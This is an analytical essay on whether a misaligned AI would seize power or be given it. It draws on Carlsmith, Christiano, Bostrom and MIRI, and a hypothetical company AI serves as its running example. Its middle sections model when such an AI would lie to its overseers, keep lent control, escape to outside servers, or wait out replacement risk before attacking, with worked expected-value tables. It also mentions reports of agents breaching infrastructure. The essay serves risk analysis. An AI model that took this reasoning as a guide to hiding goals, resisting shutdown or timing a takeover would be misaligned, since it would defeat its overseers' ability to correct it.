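# Would a capable misaligned AI need to seize power, or would people give it away?

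## What it means for an AI to be given power or to seize it

An AI takeover is an outcome in which AI systems hold decisive power over humanity, however they got it. Much of the older writing describes a machine that takes control while people try to stop it. A rival view holds that people will hand over so much authority, for ordinary commercial and political reasons, that a machine with bad goals would have little left to take. The disagreement matters in practice because guarding a data center against an AI's escape does nothing to slow a long series of decisions by managers and ministers to give AI systems more authority, even if those decisions seem sensible when they are made.

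Suppose a company's owners have installed an AI system to raise profits. It administers the servers, pays suppliers and assigns work to staff, and profits have risen. But training has also left it with a goal that nobody intended, which is to keep as much hardware as possible running copies of itself. It has the administrator passwords, so it could lock the owners out, but they would then call the police and the cloud provider. It could also propose a new data center at the next board meeting, with a good business case, and probably get one. Both actions would serve the same goal, but the AI would have the company's consent only for the data center.

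### The terms

Power here means the ability to bring about what one wants, including when others object. For an AI system, it consists mostly of money, hardware, information and authority over people or other machines. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the research by an international group of experts, defines an AI system's "access" as the channels through which it can affect the world, such as an internet connection or a cloud account, and its "permissions" as the actions it is authorized to take. The company's AI has access to everything its passwords open, but its permissions are narrower, so it could take things it was not given.

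A misaligned AI pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend and would reject. Harmless-looking training can produce such goals. In one experiment, researchers trained a game-playing agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. That mistake was harmless, but misaligned goals become a concern in systems that can plan. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, argued in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) that capable planning agents would by default have reason to gain and keep power, because power helps with many objectives. He contrasted this problem with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but does not work against the people cleaning it up.

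Delegation means people giving an AI tasks, access or decisions that they could in principle take back. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) defines it to include a transfer of authority, responsibility and accountability along with the task. Under the definition in *Delegation Rights* (2026), a paper about AI agents that act on people's online accounts, the user must be able to withdraw the authorization, and without that power the arrangement begins to resemble a transfer of the account. Handover is that kind of transfer at the scale of a society, in which people give AI final control over society's direction and keep no working way to reclaim it.

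The definition of delegation depends heavily on the words "in principle". Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, explained why in an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021). In his scenario, people have delegated their work to 100 billion AI "employees" and have no other way to get it done. The AI workforce could stop them if they tried to reverse course, and almost everyone doing anything in the world, including the AIs, would oppose the reversal. Delegation has then turned into handover, though no one chose when. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes what would keep delegation distinct from handover: effective decision rights, options for replacing the system, and institutions able to revise the arrangement. For the company, a fair test is whether the staff could run the business for a month with the AI switched off.

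Seizure means an AI gaining or keeping power against the will of those who hold it, by force, theft or deception. An AI can therefore seize power without acquiring anything new, by refusing to return what it has. A takeover also need not be planned by a single AI. In *What is it to solve the alignment problem? (Notes)*, Carlsmith distinguishes coordinated takeovers from uncoordinated ones, in which many AI systems each seek power for themselves and people end up with none.

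### From grant to seizure

Real cases would seldom be pure gifts or pure thefts. The company's AI could come by more power in at least five ways.

| Route | In the company | What the board agreed to |
|---|---|---|
| People offer power | The board puts the AI in charge of purchasing because it buys well | The new role |
| The AI asks for power | The AI proposes a data center and gives honest figures and reasons | The data center, after persuasion |
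| The AI conceals its goals | The AI makes the same proposal and lies about what the spare capacity is for | Something other than what it gets |
| People lend power and the AI keeps it | The AI receives emergency control during an outage and will not give it back | A loan |
| The AI takes power | The AI copies itself to outside servers and pays with stolen card details | Nothing |

Carlsmith describes a similar range in a later essay, *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*. He says that an AI has "gone rogue" when it seeks power in ways that neither its user nor its designer intended, such as by resisting shutdown, lying about its abilities or acquiring unauthorized resources. Scenarios differ in how much power the rogue AIs had received beforehand and how much they seized. At one extreme, an AI being tested in a high-security lab, with no job and almost no privileges, escapes and takes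 over. At the other, AIs already run the companies, governments, courts and militaries with everyone's approval, and then go rogue when nobody can stop them.

Both extremes of Carlsmith's range involve AIs seizing power. They differ in how much the seizure depends on power that people had already given to AIs. The range excludes a future in which people voluntarily give AIs enough power to run civilization and no AI ever goes rogue. Carlsmith grants that such a future could be bad, but he does not count it as a loss of control.

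His example of power lent and then kept is an AI general. A dictator gives it command of the army, and it invades a neighboring country. If the dictator wanted the invasion, the general has not gone rogue, however terrible the result, but it does go rogue if it refuses to give the army back when the dictator asks. The army is the same size before and after the refusal, so measuring how much the AI controls would not show when it seized power.

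Power granted because of deception is harder to classify. The board formally approves the data center and no passwords are stolen, but it would have refused had it known what the hardware was for. Carlsmith's definition settles the clear cases. He counts a transfer as voluntary only if nobody manipulated or coerced the people who made it, and he treats misrepresenting one's motives as rogue behavior. The lie about spare capacity therefore makes the data center a seizure, even though the board approved it.

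The awkward case is a company AI that is never asked about its goals and never volunteers them. The board that promotes it is mistaken about those goals, but the AI has done nothing to cause the mistake except work well. If that kind of mistake voids consent, nobody can ever give power to an AI whose misalignment they have failed to notice, since its goals are by definition ones they would reject. Every takeover by such an AI would then count as a seizure. Whether it needs to seize power is an open question only if some badly informed grants still count as grants. A workable rule is that a grant becomes a seizure when the AI lies, hides evidence or manipulates people to get power, or refuses to give it back.

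That distinction doesn't settle every case. Carlsmith concedes that persuasion shades into manipulation, but he thinks preventing the flagrant cases would help a lot because the borderline ones tend to matter less. The silent AI looks like one of the exceptions he allows for, because it may gain a great deal of power by doing good work and keeping quiet before it does anything flagrant.

What counts as a takeover also depends on the definition. Imagine that AIs gain legal rights and, without breaking any laws, gradually come to own most of the world's wealth and hold most of its offices. Most of them have goals that people would find alien. By the standard of Carlsmith's essay, nobody has lost control, because no AI went rogue. But Carlsmith has also used a wider definition, on which AIs have taken over whenever they end up with most of the power (he leaves out AIs that descend from human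 minds). He would call such a takeover "uncooperative" if the AIs used violence, lawbreaking or similar breaches of human norms, and "bad-future" if the resulting world has very little value. On this definition, the law-abiding AIs have carried out a cooperative takeover, which may or may not be a bad-future one.

Two forecasters could thus agree on every event of the coming century and still give different probabilities of takeover. They would also want different safety work. Training AIs never to lie, steal or resist shutdown addresses uncooperative takeover but does little about a law-abiding AI majority whose aims are alien to ours. Carlsmith thinks people in the field have too often conflated the two problems.

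### Three readings of "need"

The question of whether a misaligned AI would need to seize power is similarly ambiguous, because "need" can refer to what is possible, what the AI would choose, or the order of events.

One reading of the question is whether it is possible for an AI to gain decisive power only through what people grant it, without any lie, theft or refusal. In the company example, this depends on the owners, who may happily give the AI control of purchasing, hiring and the building program but never give up the right to switch it off.

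If the question is about what the AI would choose to do, an AI might seize power even when it could gain it peacefully. Suppose its owners would give it everything within ten years, but it expects them to replace it with a newer model in two. Seizing power now, though risky, may serve its goal better than waiting to be given power, which is safer but would happen too late.

On the reading about order, the question is only whether people give an AI some power before it seizes more, and very often they would. If the company's AI locks its owners out, it does so with passwords they gave it. It was given power and also seized it, and the earlier gifts did not remove the need for the seizure. Carlsmith's range is about order in this sense, so an example from the end where people give the most power does not show that an AI could do without a seizure.

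Evidence for one reading is of little use for the others. For example, figures on how many firms let AI agents move money would help us work out the order of events. We could infer little from them about whether the same firms would give up the ability to stop those agents, and nothing about how long a misaligned agent would be willing to wait.

### Two pictures of losing control

The picture of seizure owes much to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which describes an AI whose final goal is to please its sponsor, and which works out that it can do this best by turning the sponsor into a "grinning idiot". If the AI already has a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a large enough lead in capability to take control of the world, any attempt to stop it fails. If it does not, it may hide the idea until it is too strong to resist, a pattern Bostrom named the treacherous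 turn. Consent plays only a small part in this scenario. People may keep the AI running because it behaves well, but its own capability makes it unstoppable, whatever official positions or accounts they have given it.

In *What failure looks like* (2019), Christiano argued that AI failure would probably not resemble the stereotype of a malicious machine that surprises its creators. The first of his two scenarios, "going out with a whimper", does not require any AI to seek power. It starts from the fact that trial and error works well on goals that are easy to measure and badly on the goals people care about. For example, it is easier to reduce reported crime than actual crime, and easier to persuade a user than to inform them. Machine learning widens this gap. Companies, police forces and legislatures come to rely on systems that optimize measurable proxies, until investors "own" thriving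 firms while their advisers manipulate them into believing that their money has had some effect on the world. People notice problems and patch them for a while, until the patching becomes too complicated for human reasoning. There may be no moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong.

In the other part, "going out with a bang", some AI systems do seek influence. Training may not weed them out, because scoring well in training is a good strategy for a system that seeks influence. At first they look harmless and make themselves useful, earning money for their owners and giving sound advice so that more people will consult them. Testing for good behavior can make matters worse by rewarding the systems that are best at seeming good. Eventually society depends on automation so heavily that it could not recover from many systems failing together, and then the influence-seekers no longer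 gain by behaving well. Christiano expected the breakdown to come during some other crisis, such as a war or a serious cyberattack.

The second half of the essay mostly ends in an abrupt and destructive loss of control, though people sometimes remember the essay as a story about slow decline alone. It also includes a version without visible catastrophe, which comes closest to a loss of control without a coup. In that version, military leaders issue an order and find that nobody carries it out, and their attempts to respond run through the same automated institutions. They still hold their offices, and no one can say exactly when they lost power. Christiano presented this as a sketch and wrote that any precise vision of catastrophe was bound to be highly unlikely. The same caution applies to Bostrom's sponsor scenario. Christiano and Bostrom both argued from incentives, and neither could point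 to an actual case.

The two pictures differ partly because they assume different speeds of AI progress. In a fast takeoff, AI goes from roughly human level to vastly superhuman in weeks or months. In a slow takeoff, this takes years. Christiano mainly had a slow takeoff in mind, and he expected faster progress to bring events closer to the stereotype.

### Active and passive loss of control

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* draws a similar distinction between active and passive loss of control. It defines loss of control as one or more AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. In active loss of control, AI systems undermine oversight, for example by disabling monitoring or concealing what they do. Passive loss of control comes from broad adoption, as people rely too heavily on AI for decisions and other important functions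 of society. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, restate the 2025 edition's fuller account, in which competitive pressure and strong trust lead people to delegate important decisions to AI, and those decisions then become too complex or opaque for people to oversee in practice.

Active and passive loss of control correspond closely, but not exactly, to an AI seizing power and being given it. Active and passive describe what the AI does to oversight, while seizing and giving also depend on what people agreed to. Passive loss of control can happen without any misaligned AI, as in the first half of Christiano's essay. It can also happen when a misaligned AI never misbehaves and accepts each promotion, and the passive label then leaves out the AI's misalignment, which people would badly want to know about.

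Most of the evidence in these assessments concerns active loss of control, largely because of how they were scoped. A footnote in the 2026 report limits its chapter on loss of control to active scenarios and leaves part of the passive kind to a chapter on human autonomy. Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of properties such as deception and self-preservation, judged loss of control "weakly plausible" on that evidence, and left passive loss of control out of their scope. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, defines loss of control as people being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system, which covers both kinds. The panel, which the UN General Assembly established in 2025, applied this definition to an active case, in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into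 the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. Such an incident shows that AI agents sometimes take access that nobody has given them, but it cannot show how much people would give them if they asked.

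## The AI's choice between taking power, waiting and accepting what is offered

Whether a misaligned AI would choose to seize power depends on its alternatives. Suppose a company's AI wants as much hardware as it can get. It could lock the owners out now, keep doing good work and try to take over in a few years when it runs more of the company, or settle for whatever hardware the board agrees to buy. These options can be compared by how good each possible outcome would be for the AI and how likely that outcome is.

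### Which AIs face the choice

Many AI systems never face this choice. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (Carlsmith, 2024) sets out the conditions that must hold before an AI could rationally try to take over the world. Four of them concern how the AI acts. It must be able to search through plans, choose one and carry it out. Its behavior in the case at hand must come from that planning, whereas a chatbot can write a decent business plan without choosing its words for their effects on the world. It must stick to the plan, which people often fail to do when they resolve to go to the gym. And its search must include plans for a takeover, so it needs to know enough about the world to see how one could work.

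An AI may decide against a takeover because the plan is bad by its own standards, as it would be for someone sent to fetch coffee. It may also overlook a plan it would have favored, in which case people are safe only until it finds it.

Two more conditions concern goals. The AI must care about some outcome in the world, and it must care about outcomes far enough ahead for a takeover to succeed and for the power to be useful. An AI that has five minutes to deliver coffee gains nothing from a takeover that takes a year. Carlsmith expects developers to build AIs that meet most of these conditions, because an AI that can run a company has to plan and get results. He is least sure about the time horizon. The company's AI meets all six conditions by assumption.

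### Five factors

An AI of this kind compares its favorite takeover plan with its best plan that does not involve takeover, which Carlsmith calls the best benign alternative. He names five factors that determine which plan the AI prefers.

| Factor | Symbol | For the company's AI |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the best benign alternative | B | The value of the hardware it can expect if it keeps working for the owners |
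| Ambition | T | The value of the world it would control after a successful takeover |
| Inhibition | I | How much it dislikes the lying, theft or violence on the way there |
| Chance of success | p | How likely it thinks the plan is to work |
| Aversion to failure | F | The value of a failed attempt, which may be negative; the lower F is, the stronger the aversion |

Carlsmith drew the comparison as a diagram. Written as expected values, it has the AI attempt a takeover if

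p(T − I) + (1 − p)F > B.

So long as success is better for the AI than failure, p must therefore exceed (B − F) / (T − I − F). Suppose, for illustration, that control is worth 1, the inhibitions reduce that value by 0.1 and the benign alternative is worth 0.3. The AI then needs a 33% chance of success if failure is worth 0, and 68% if failure is worth −1. Subtracting I from T is a simplification, since Carlsmith does not assume that the two combine in this way, and an inhibition may work more like a flat prohibition than a deduction.

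The framework shows that the older arguments for AI catastrophe, including Bostrom's, depend on the premise that an AI could take over very easily and in many different ways. With p close to 1, the AI can ignore the consequences of failure. With many routes open, it can find one that its inhibitions do not rule out. Its choice then depends only on whether T is greater than B, and for most goals a little more power helps at least slightly. Bostrom's example of this is an AI that takes over the world to make sure it has really produced its one paperclip. Carlsmith points out that even a 1% chance of losing the paperclip in the attempt would make that plan much less appealing.

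T may also be smaller than it looks, because it depends on the kind of takeover available. A peaceful kingdom worth having may not be worth conquering if the only way to do so is to destroy it with nuclear weapons.

B is harder to settle. One reply to Carlsmith's essay put the value of benign alternatives to a misaligned AI very close to zero, on the grounds that its values and ours would hardly overlap. *A Very Simple Model of AI Dealmaking* describes such an AI, which wants exactly seventeen tungsten cubes on the moon on Christmas Day 2100. Nobody else wants the cubes, so unless someone promises to build them, good behavior gets the AI nothing. It also has nothing to lose by failing, so any real chance of takeover is an improvement. Only habits and rules learned in training hold this AI back. The company's AI is in a better position, because its owners also want more hardware as long as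 hardware is profitable. Two equally misaligned AIs can therefore differ greatly in how much they gain by obeying.

### How delegation changes the comparison

Delegation raises both B and p. When the board puts the AI in charge of purchasing, the AI can lawfully get more of what it wants, so it has less to gain from a takeover. But the job also gives it supplier accounts, a budget and staff who are used to following its instructions, all of which would make a later takeover more likely to succeed.

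In a 2025 restatement of the framework, Carlsmith uses the example of an employee deciding whether to steal from her company by hacking its payment system. A raise would give her less reason to steal. A promotion to run the payment system would bring the same raise, but it would also make the theft much easier.

Whether delegation makes an attack more likely therefore depends on which effect is larger. In the simplest case, T is 1, I and F are both 0, and the AI attacks when p is greater than B. Suppose B starts at 0.3 and p at 0.2. If a promotion raises B to 0.5 and p to 0.4, the AI still prefers to obey. If the promotion raises p to 0.6 instead, the AI attacks, even though its job is now better than it has ever been. The board knows roughly what it has granted the AI, but may have little idea what the AI could do with it.

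### When to act

The analysis so far assumes that the AI chooses only once. It can also wait to make an attempt until delegation has raised p, but waiting carries replacement risk, the chance that its developers retrain it, shut it down or replace it before it can act on its goals.

The numbers that follow are an illustration and not an estimate. Control is worth 1 to the AI and failure 0. It has no inhibitions, and working for people is worth nothing to it except as a way of getting into position. An attempt today has a 20% chance of success. Delegation adds 15 percentage points a year until the chance reaches 95%, where it stays. If q is the yearly replacement risk and p(t) the chance of success after t years, then a plan to attack after t years is worth

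p(t) × (1 − q)^t,

the chance of success at that point multiplied by the chance that the AI is still there to try.

| Years waited | Chance of success | Value at 10% yearly risk | Value at 30% | Value at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 1 | 35% | 0.315 | 0.245 | 0.175 |
| 2 | 50% | 0.405 | 0.245 | 0.125 |
| 3 | 65% | 0.474 | 0.223 | 0.081 |
| 4 | 80% | 0.525 | 0.192 | 0.050 |
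| 5 | 95% | 0.561 | 0.160 | 0.030 |
| 6 | 95% | 0.505 | 0.112 | 0.015 |

If the AI faces a 10% risk of being replaced each year, it does best to wait five years before attacking. It has a 59% chance of lasting that long, and the plan is worth about 0.56, compared with 0.20 for attacking now. After the fifth year its chance of success stops rising, so further delay only adds risk. If the yearly risk is 50%, attacking now is best. Waiting a year is better than attacking now only if 0.35 × (1 − q) is greater than 0.20, where q is the yearly risk of replacement, so q must be below about 43%. Above that level, waiting longer than a year doesn't help either, because each further year raises the chance of success by a smaller proportion than the year before.

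Because control counts as 1 and failure as 0, the same figures give the probability that this AI ends up in control. A yearly replacement risk of 50% leads the AI to attack immediately, but it also lowers the chance of takeover from 56% to 20%. This seems to favor replacing AIs often, but each replacement may also be misaligned and face the same choice. If three models in a row each attempted a takeover with a 20% chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed is about 49%. The risk would then depend heavily on what people did after the first failure.

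### Where replacement risk comes from

An AI that waits can lose its chance to take power in several ways. Further training may change its goals by accident, or its developers may change them on purpose with a new alignment method. The company may drop the model for a better one, or a rival's AI may take power first. For an AI with the original goal, having training replace it with another strange goal is about as bad as deletion, even though the change makes little difference to us. The AI has to weigh how fast its goal is likely to drift against how fast its chances of success are improving.

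Carlsmith's report on scheming AIs (2023) raised a doubt about whether AIs would bide their time. Behaving well during training is worthwhile for an AI only if its goals have a good enough chance of surviving training and later gaining enough power to justify what it gives up in the meantime. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) gives a reason to wait. People would shut down an AI if they found out that it planned to tamper with its own reward signal, so it would have to wait until it had a workable takeover plan. Both points can be true of the same AI, which may then have no good time to act.

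*A "Weak" AGI May Attempt an Unlikely-to-Succeed Takeover*, an essay from the time of GPT-4, describes a hypothetical successor to that model that has just finished training and is being tested. The successor has its own goals and knows that a fine-tuned version of itself, presumably with other goals, will soon replace it. It also suspects that a competitor is training a rival, or may already have trained one. The essay concludes that this AI would do best to attempt a takeover even with very little chance of success. If so, the first AI to try could be much weaker than the superintelligence of older stories, perhaps better than people at some of the necessary tasks and worse at others. Security measures that would be useless against a superintelligence might stop it.

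The conclusion depends on what the AI expects of its successors. If later AIs are likely to want some of the same things, it can wait and hope that one of them wins. A small overlap in goals is enough to make waiting the better choice. In the illustration at 50% risk, suppose that a replaced AI expects a value of v from its successors, and that a failed attack would alarm people so much that no successor got a chance. Waiting a year is then worth 0.175 + 0.5v, which is more than attacking now is worth if v is above 0.05.

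*Making Deals with Early Schemers* (2025) considers three ways an early AI might benefit from its successors: they might happen to share its goals, they might reward it for having helped them, or it might secretly shape their training. It gives reasons to doubt all three, especially the last, since the AI would have to succeed where its own developers failed, while working in secret and with less feedback. In the essay's story, an AI finds security holes in its data center, judges that none is worth the risk of exploiting, and never attempts a takeover. A more capable model replaces it within the year and eventually takes over, so the first AI gains nothing by waiting, and people learn nothing from it.

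Even a low risk of shutdown can give a patient AI a reason to take control. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, models an AI that earns a reward r in each period until people shut it down, with probability q per period. The AI discounts future reward by a factor γ per period, which is just under 1 if it is patient. Serving people until shutdown is worth r / (1 − γ(1 − q)). Taking control brings a one-time loss C and then secures the reward for good, which is worth γr / (1 − γ) − C. With γ at 0.99 and q at 1%, service is worth about 50 periods of reward and control is worth 99 before subtracting C. The AI would therefore take control if C were below about 49 periods of reward. With no shutdown risk, service is worth 100 periods of reward and the AI has no reason to take control.

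Saklakov assumes that a takeover always succeeds, which overstates how readily the AI would attack. If an attempt can fail, and failure leaves the AI with nothing, the same AI needs about a 51% chance of success before it would fight, even if fighting itself loses it nothing. If the shutdown risk rises to 10% per period, a chance of about 9% is enough. The model also leaves out the possibility that the AI's chances improve over time, so its AI attacks immediately or never. In the illustration, the AI's only reason to wait is that delegation improves its chances.

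Replacement may also determine which misaligned AIs remain. Suppose an AI begins to promote its own aims in small ways, such as by slanting its advice to customers, and its developers notice and retrain it. An AI with far more power could resist retraining, and one with almost no power would do nothing the developers could notice. On this argument, the misaligned AIs that remain would have either almost no power or a great deal. Hiding until one large step was possible would then look like a better strategy than taking modest steps toward the goal.

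This argument holds only if developers notice what the AI is doing and object. The company's AI gets its extra hardware through proposals that make money, so nobody has a reason to retrain it, and it could hold a moderate amount of power for years. Retraining can also favor manipulation that developers cannot detect. Christiano saw much the same problem in testing for good behavior.

### Accepting a grant

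The AI could also accept a share of power and never attack. Suppose this grant is secure, meaning that people cannot withdraw it and it keeps serving the AI's goal whatever happens to the AI, though a real grant might not carry over to a successor model. If total control is worth 1 and failure 0, and the AI values power in proportion to how much it gets, it prefers the grant to an immediate attack only if the share is larger than the attack's chance of success.

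Political scientists use the same reasoning about wars between states. *Will Competition over Advanced AI Lead to War?* gives the example of a country with an 80% chance of beating another. Both countries do better if they divide what is in dispute roughly 80 to 20 and avoid the destruction of a war. The philosopher Simon Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), applies this model to people and AIs of roughly human-level power. War gives each side a chance of winning everything in dispute, minus its losses from fighting, while a bargain guarantees each side a share. Because of those losses, the AI should be willing to accept a share smaller than its chance of winning. If it has a 60% chance of winning and its losses would equal a tenth of the total, any secure share above 50% is better than war. Goldstein excludes AIs vastly stronger than people, because they would lose almost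 nothing by fighting.

A stronger AI must therefore be offered more before it will accept. In the illustration, the AI does better today by accepting a secure 25% share than by attacking. By the fifth year, with the same goals, it would turn down anything below 95%.

Because the AI can also wait, it will accept a grant only if the grant is worth more than its best plan, not just more than an immediate attack. At a 10% yearly risk of replacement, the best plan is worth 0.56, so the AI would refuse a secure half of everything even though an attack today would probably fail. At a 50% risk, it would accept anything above 20%. Frequent replacement makes an AI willing to accept a smaller share, but it also makes the AI attack sooner if nobody offers enough.

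Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, reaches a related result by looking at how much the AI depends on people. In his model, people and an AI divide a fixed stock of resources. If the AI does not care about people and could produce 70% of its full output without them, it will not accept less than 70% of the resources. If people could also inflict losses on it equal to 20% of its full output, it would accept as little as 50%. Such an AI would have no reason to leave people anything if it did not need them and they could not harm it. Greater capability does not directly change the share the AI would accept, because it raises the AI's gains from cooperating and from going its own way in the same proportion. It matters indirectly, because Mohseni assumes that more capable AIs will need people less and be harder to harm.

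All of this concerns secure grants, and ordinary delegation isn't secure. To make a grant secure, people would have to give up the ability to take it back. They would also need some assurance that the AI won't seek more later. Mohseni again draws on the theory of war, in which a party whose power is growing cannot credibly promise to keep to today's terms once it is stronger. An AI that gladly accepts 25% now may find in five years that it could take the rest.

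How much people would need to offer also depends on how much the AI values additional resources. If half the available resources would give an AI nine-tenths of the value of having everything, a secure half is better for it than any attack with less than a 90% chance of success. For an AI that values every additional share equally, half the resources are worth only half as much as all of them. It is also unclear whether people and AIs could negotiate such terms, and who could promise them on humanity's behalf.

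### One agent, accurate beliefs and long-term goals

The calculations above treat the AI as a single agent. A deployed model runs as many copies, most of which may last only for one task. Carlsmith notes in his 2025 essay that even copies of one model might be "selfish", each wanting power for itself. A selfish copy that lasts only for one task cannot wait five years. Copies that share a goal can leave later copies to pursue it, but they have to coordinate without people noticing.

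AIs with different goals would also have to share control after a takeover. If ten of them would share it equally, even a takeover that is certain to succeed is worth only 0.1 to each, less than a benign alternative worth 0.15. Carlsmith adds that anyone who predicts an alliance of AIs has to explain why the AIs would team up with each other and not with people. But copies of one model tend to be aligned or misaligned together, so a developer who finds one misaligned copy should worry about all of them.

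An AI's goals may change from one prompt to the next. The essay on "weak" AGI suggests that an AI with unstable goals might have to act within a single conversation. *A Taxonomy of Barriers to Trading with Early Misaligned AIs* separates goals that vary with the context from goals that change over time. Either kind makes waiting less attractive, because any power the AI gained would go to a later self that may want something else.

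Another large assumption is that the AI's beliefs are accurate. Goldstein expects both sides to misjudge their chances, since AI capabilities are hard to measure and nobody has fought such a war. Suppose the AI in the illustration, at 10% replacement risk, believes that its chance of success today is 60% when it is really 20%, and is right about everything else. It will plan to attack after two years instead of five. At the two-year point, it will expect a 90% chance of success but actually have a 50% chance. If many AIs face this choice and their estimates vary, the first to attack will tend to be those that overestimate their chances. Early attempts would then fail more often than the AIs expected, and would be weak evidence of how a better-informed AI would behave.

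Nor do AIs simply pick the option with the highest expected value. In *A Very Simple Model of AI Dealmaking*, the probability that an AI complies is

1 / (1 + exp(−Λ − βΔ)).

Here Λ measures how strongly human habits and trained rules favor compliance, Δ is how much better compliance serves the AI's goal than defiance does (negative if defiance is better), and β is how hard the AI optimizes for its goal. If, for illustration, Λ is 3 and Δ is −0.5, defiance would serve the AI's goal better, but the AI still complies about 88% of the time when β is 2. When β is 10, it complies about 12% of the time. In this model, comparing expected values is a poor way to predict what an AI that mostly follows habit will do, but it works better the harder the AI optimizes for its goal.

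The remaining assumption is that the AI cares about the distant future. Impatience has the same effect as replacement risk. If the AI in the illustration values control 10% less for every year it waits, on top of a 10% replacement risk, it behaves as if the risk were 19%, and its best wait falls from five years to three. If it cares about nothing beyond next month, none of these plans helps it.

People disagree about how far ahead real AIs will care. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* considers an AI trained to maximize its total reward over unlimited time. Carlsmith thinks the assumption of such a long horizon is generally a weak part of the case for takeover. Many useful tasks are short, and he sees no strong commercial reason to build AIs that optimize over unlimited time. But some customers will want an AI to manage a retirement portfolio or to make a company grow over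 the next five years, as long as the best wait in the illustration. Training could also produce a longer horizon than anyone intended, for example if an AI that has learned to avoid harm counts harm in the far future too.

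## How people come to hand power to AI

A misaligned AI that waits is relying on people to keep giving it more to do. Some writers think people very probably will, and that they will give away so much power that the AI never has to seize any. They argue that people put the most capable AI system to the most uses. Checking its work takes time, so people who check less get ahead of people who check more. Others come to depend on what the AI produces, and eventually removing it would do so much damage that hardly anyone would agree to try.

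Matthew Barnett, who writes about AI and economic growth, thinks a sudden AI coup is possible but "not necessary", since people will hand over control voluntarily. He wants them to do it responsibly. He worries more about how widely people will use AI than about particular abilities that concern many others, such as an AI's awareness of its own situation. He therefore considers the ability to do paid work the most important one. An AI that understood its situation perfectly would concern him less if it had no economic importance.

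### From the best system to one that nobody can remove

*Takeover Not Required* (2025) describes each step by which people could come to hand power to AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants AI developers to stop before they build superintelligence, published the essay in a series whose authors speak only for themselves. The essay begins with how readily people have adopted AI so far. In 2016 Google used a DeepMind system to cut the energy needed to cool its servers by 40%. Safety researchers once argued about how tightly developers would confine an advanced AI, and whether they would cut it off from every network. But because it worked and made money, developers let their models run code with little oversight, and customers rushed to connect the models to their own tools and databases.

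The essay then argues that any AI system powerful enough to threaten humanity would probably be the best available at a very wide range of tasks. People install the best system wherever they can, so by the time this one became dangerous, it would already be running much of the economy and would not need to seize control.

Developers use a new model themselves before they sell it, so for a while the most powerful AI may have no role in any bank or power grid. Its role inside the company that built it may matter more.

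In the essay's example of why people stop checking, two investment firms have equally good trading AIs. One has a team work out why the AI recommends each trade before carrying it out, while the other follows the recommendations blindly. Once the AIs reliably beat human traders, the second firm makes far more money because it can make hundreds or thousands more trades a day.

As a hypothetical example, suppose an AI's trades earn $100 each on average, but one in 10,000 goes disastrously wrong. A careful firm has analysts check every trade, so it makes only 100 a day, avoids every disaster and earns about $10,000 a day. A careless firm makes 1,000 trades a day and earns about $100,000, with a disaster roughly every ten days. The careless firm stays ahead unless each disaster costs it more than about $900,000, and it can ignore any losses that fall on outsiders. If the AI is misaligned but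 biding its time, the careless firm's advantage is even larger, because all the trades are good and the careful firm is paying analysts who find nothing.

People may also become unable to check an AI's advice, however much time and money they spend. They would want a superintelligence to solve problems that are too complex for them, such as curing all cancers, so they should expect not to understand some of its plans. A firm that acts only on plans its staff understand would then give up the most valuable ones.

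In the last steps, people come to depend on AI. A hospital might adopt AI and go from saving 100 patients a week to saving 200. If it later proposes to remove the AI, people will see the proposal as causing 100 more deaths a week, not as a return to the standard they accepted a few years ago. With each new generation of AI, people would lose more by going back, while experts continue to disagree about whether the current generation is dangerous.

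MIRI's essay calls "we can just shut it down" a fabricated option, meaning it is physically possible but nobody should count on it. When Thomas Edison died in 1931, the US government considered cutting the nation's electricity for two minutes as a tribute. Critics objected to the cost and danger, and the country instead dimmed its lights voluntarily for one minute. Shutting down AI would take far longer, and governments that distrust each other would have to agree about a threat that many people would call invented. The essay adds that advanced AI has no off switch, and that it is unclear what would happen if a president ordered every lab to close.

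Events at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 are a small test of this prediction. In July the company discovered that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company shut down a service used in training and, for two weeks, paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models intended for deployment. In August it found preliminary evidence that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, and moved work on the model into more secure environments. Over the following week, the computing power going to Astra-class models in the workloads it tracked fell by a further 59%.

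So a company did restrict a valuable system on ambiguous evidence while competition was intense. But it didn't need anyone else's agreement, and no hospital had to give anything up. Researchers also moved much of the computing power to other models, which received 17% more. This made up for about 85% of the decline.

The last step of the chain has a weakness. Withdrawing one AI is much easier than withdrawing AI in general, and according to the essay itself, AI is making it easier to switch from one system to another. A society that cannot do without AI can still replace this year's model with a competitor's. Humanity's dependence on AI therefore doesn't protect a misaligned AI with unusual goals from being replaced, unless its successors share those goals, perhaps because it helped to shape those successors.

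The essay's title is also a little stronger than its argument. The superintelligence it describes gets control of important systems without any hostile act, but it would still be seizing power if it then turned them to its own purposes.

### Losing influence when no AI seeks power

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could permanently lose their influence over society even if AI improves only in small steps and no AI system tries to gain power.

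Kulveit and colleagues start from the view that economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well, for two reasons. People steer these systems explicitly, for example by voting, striking or boycotting a company. The systems also depend on people, and so have to keep them reasonably healthy, educated and cooperative whether or not anyone votes for it. Kulveit and colleagues call this second influence implicit, and they think it matters more. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of GDP, and about 60% goes to pay for labor. Firms make what people want because people have money, and most people have money because firms need their work.

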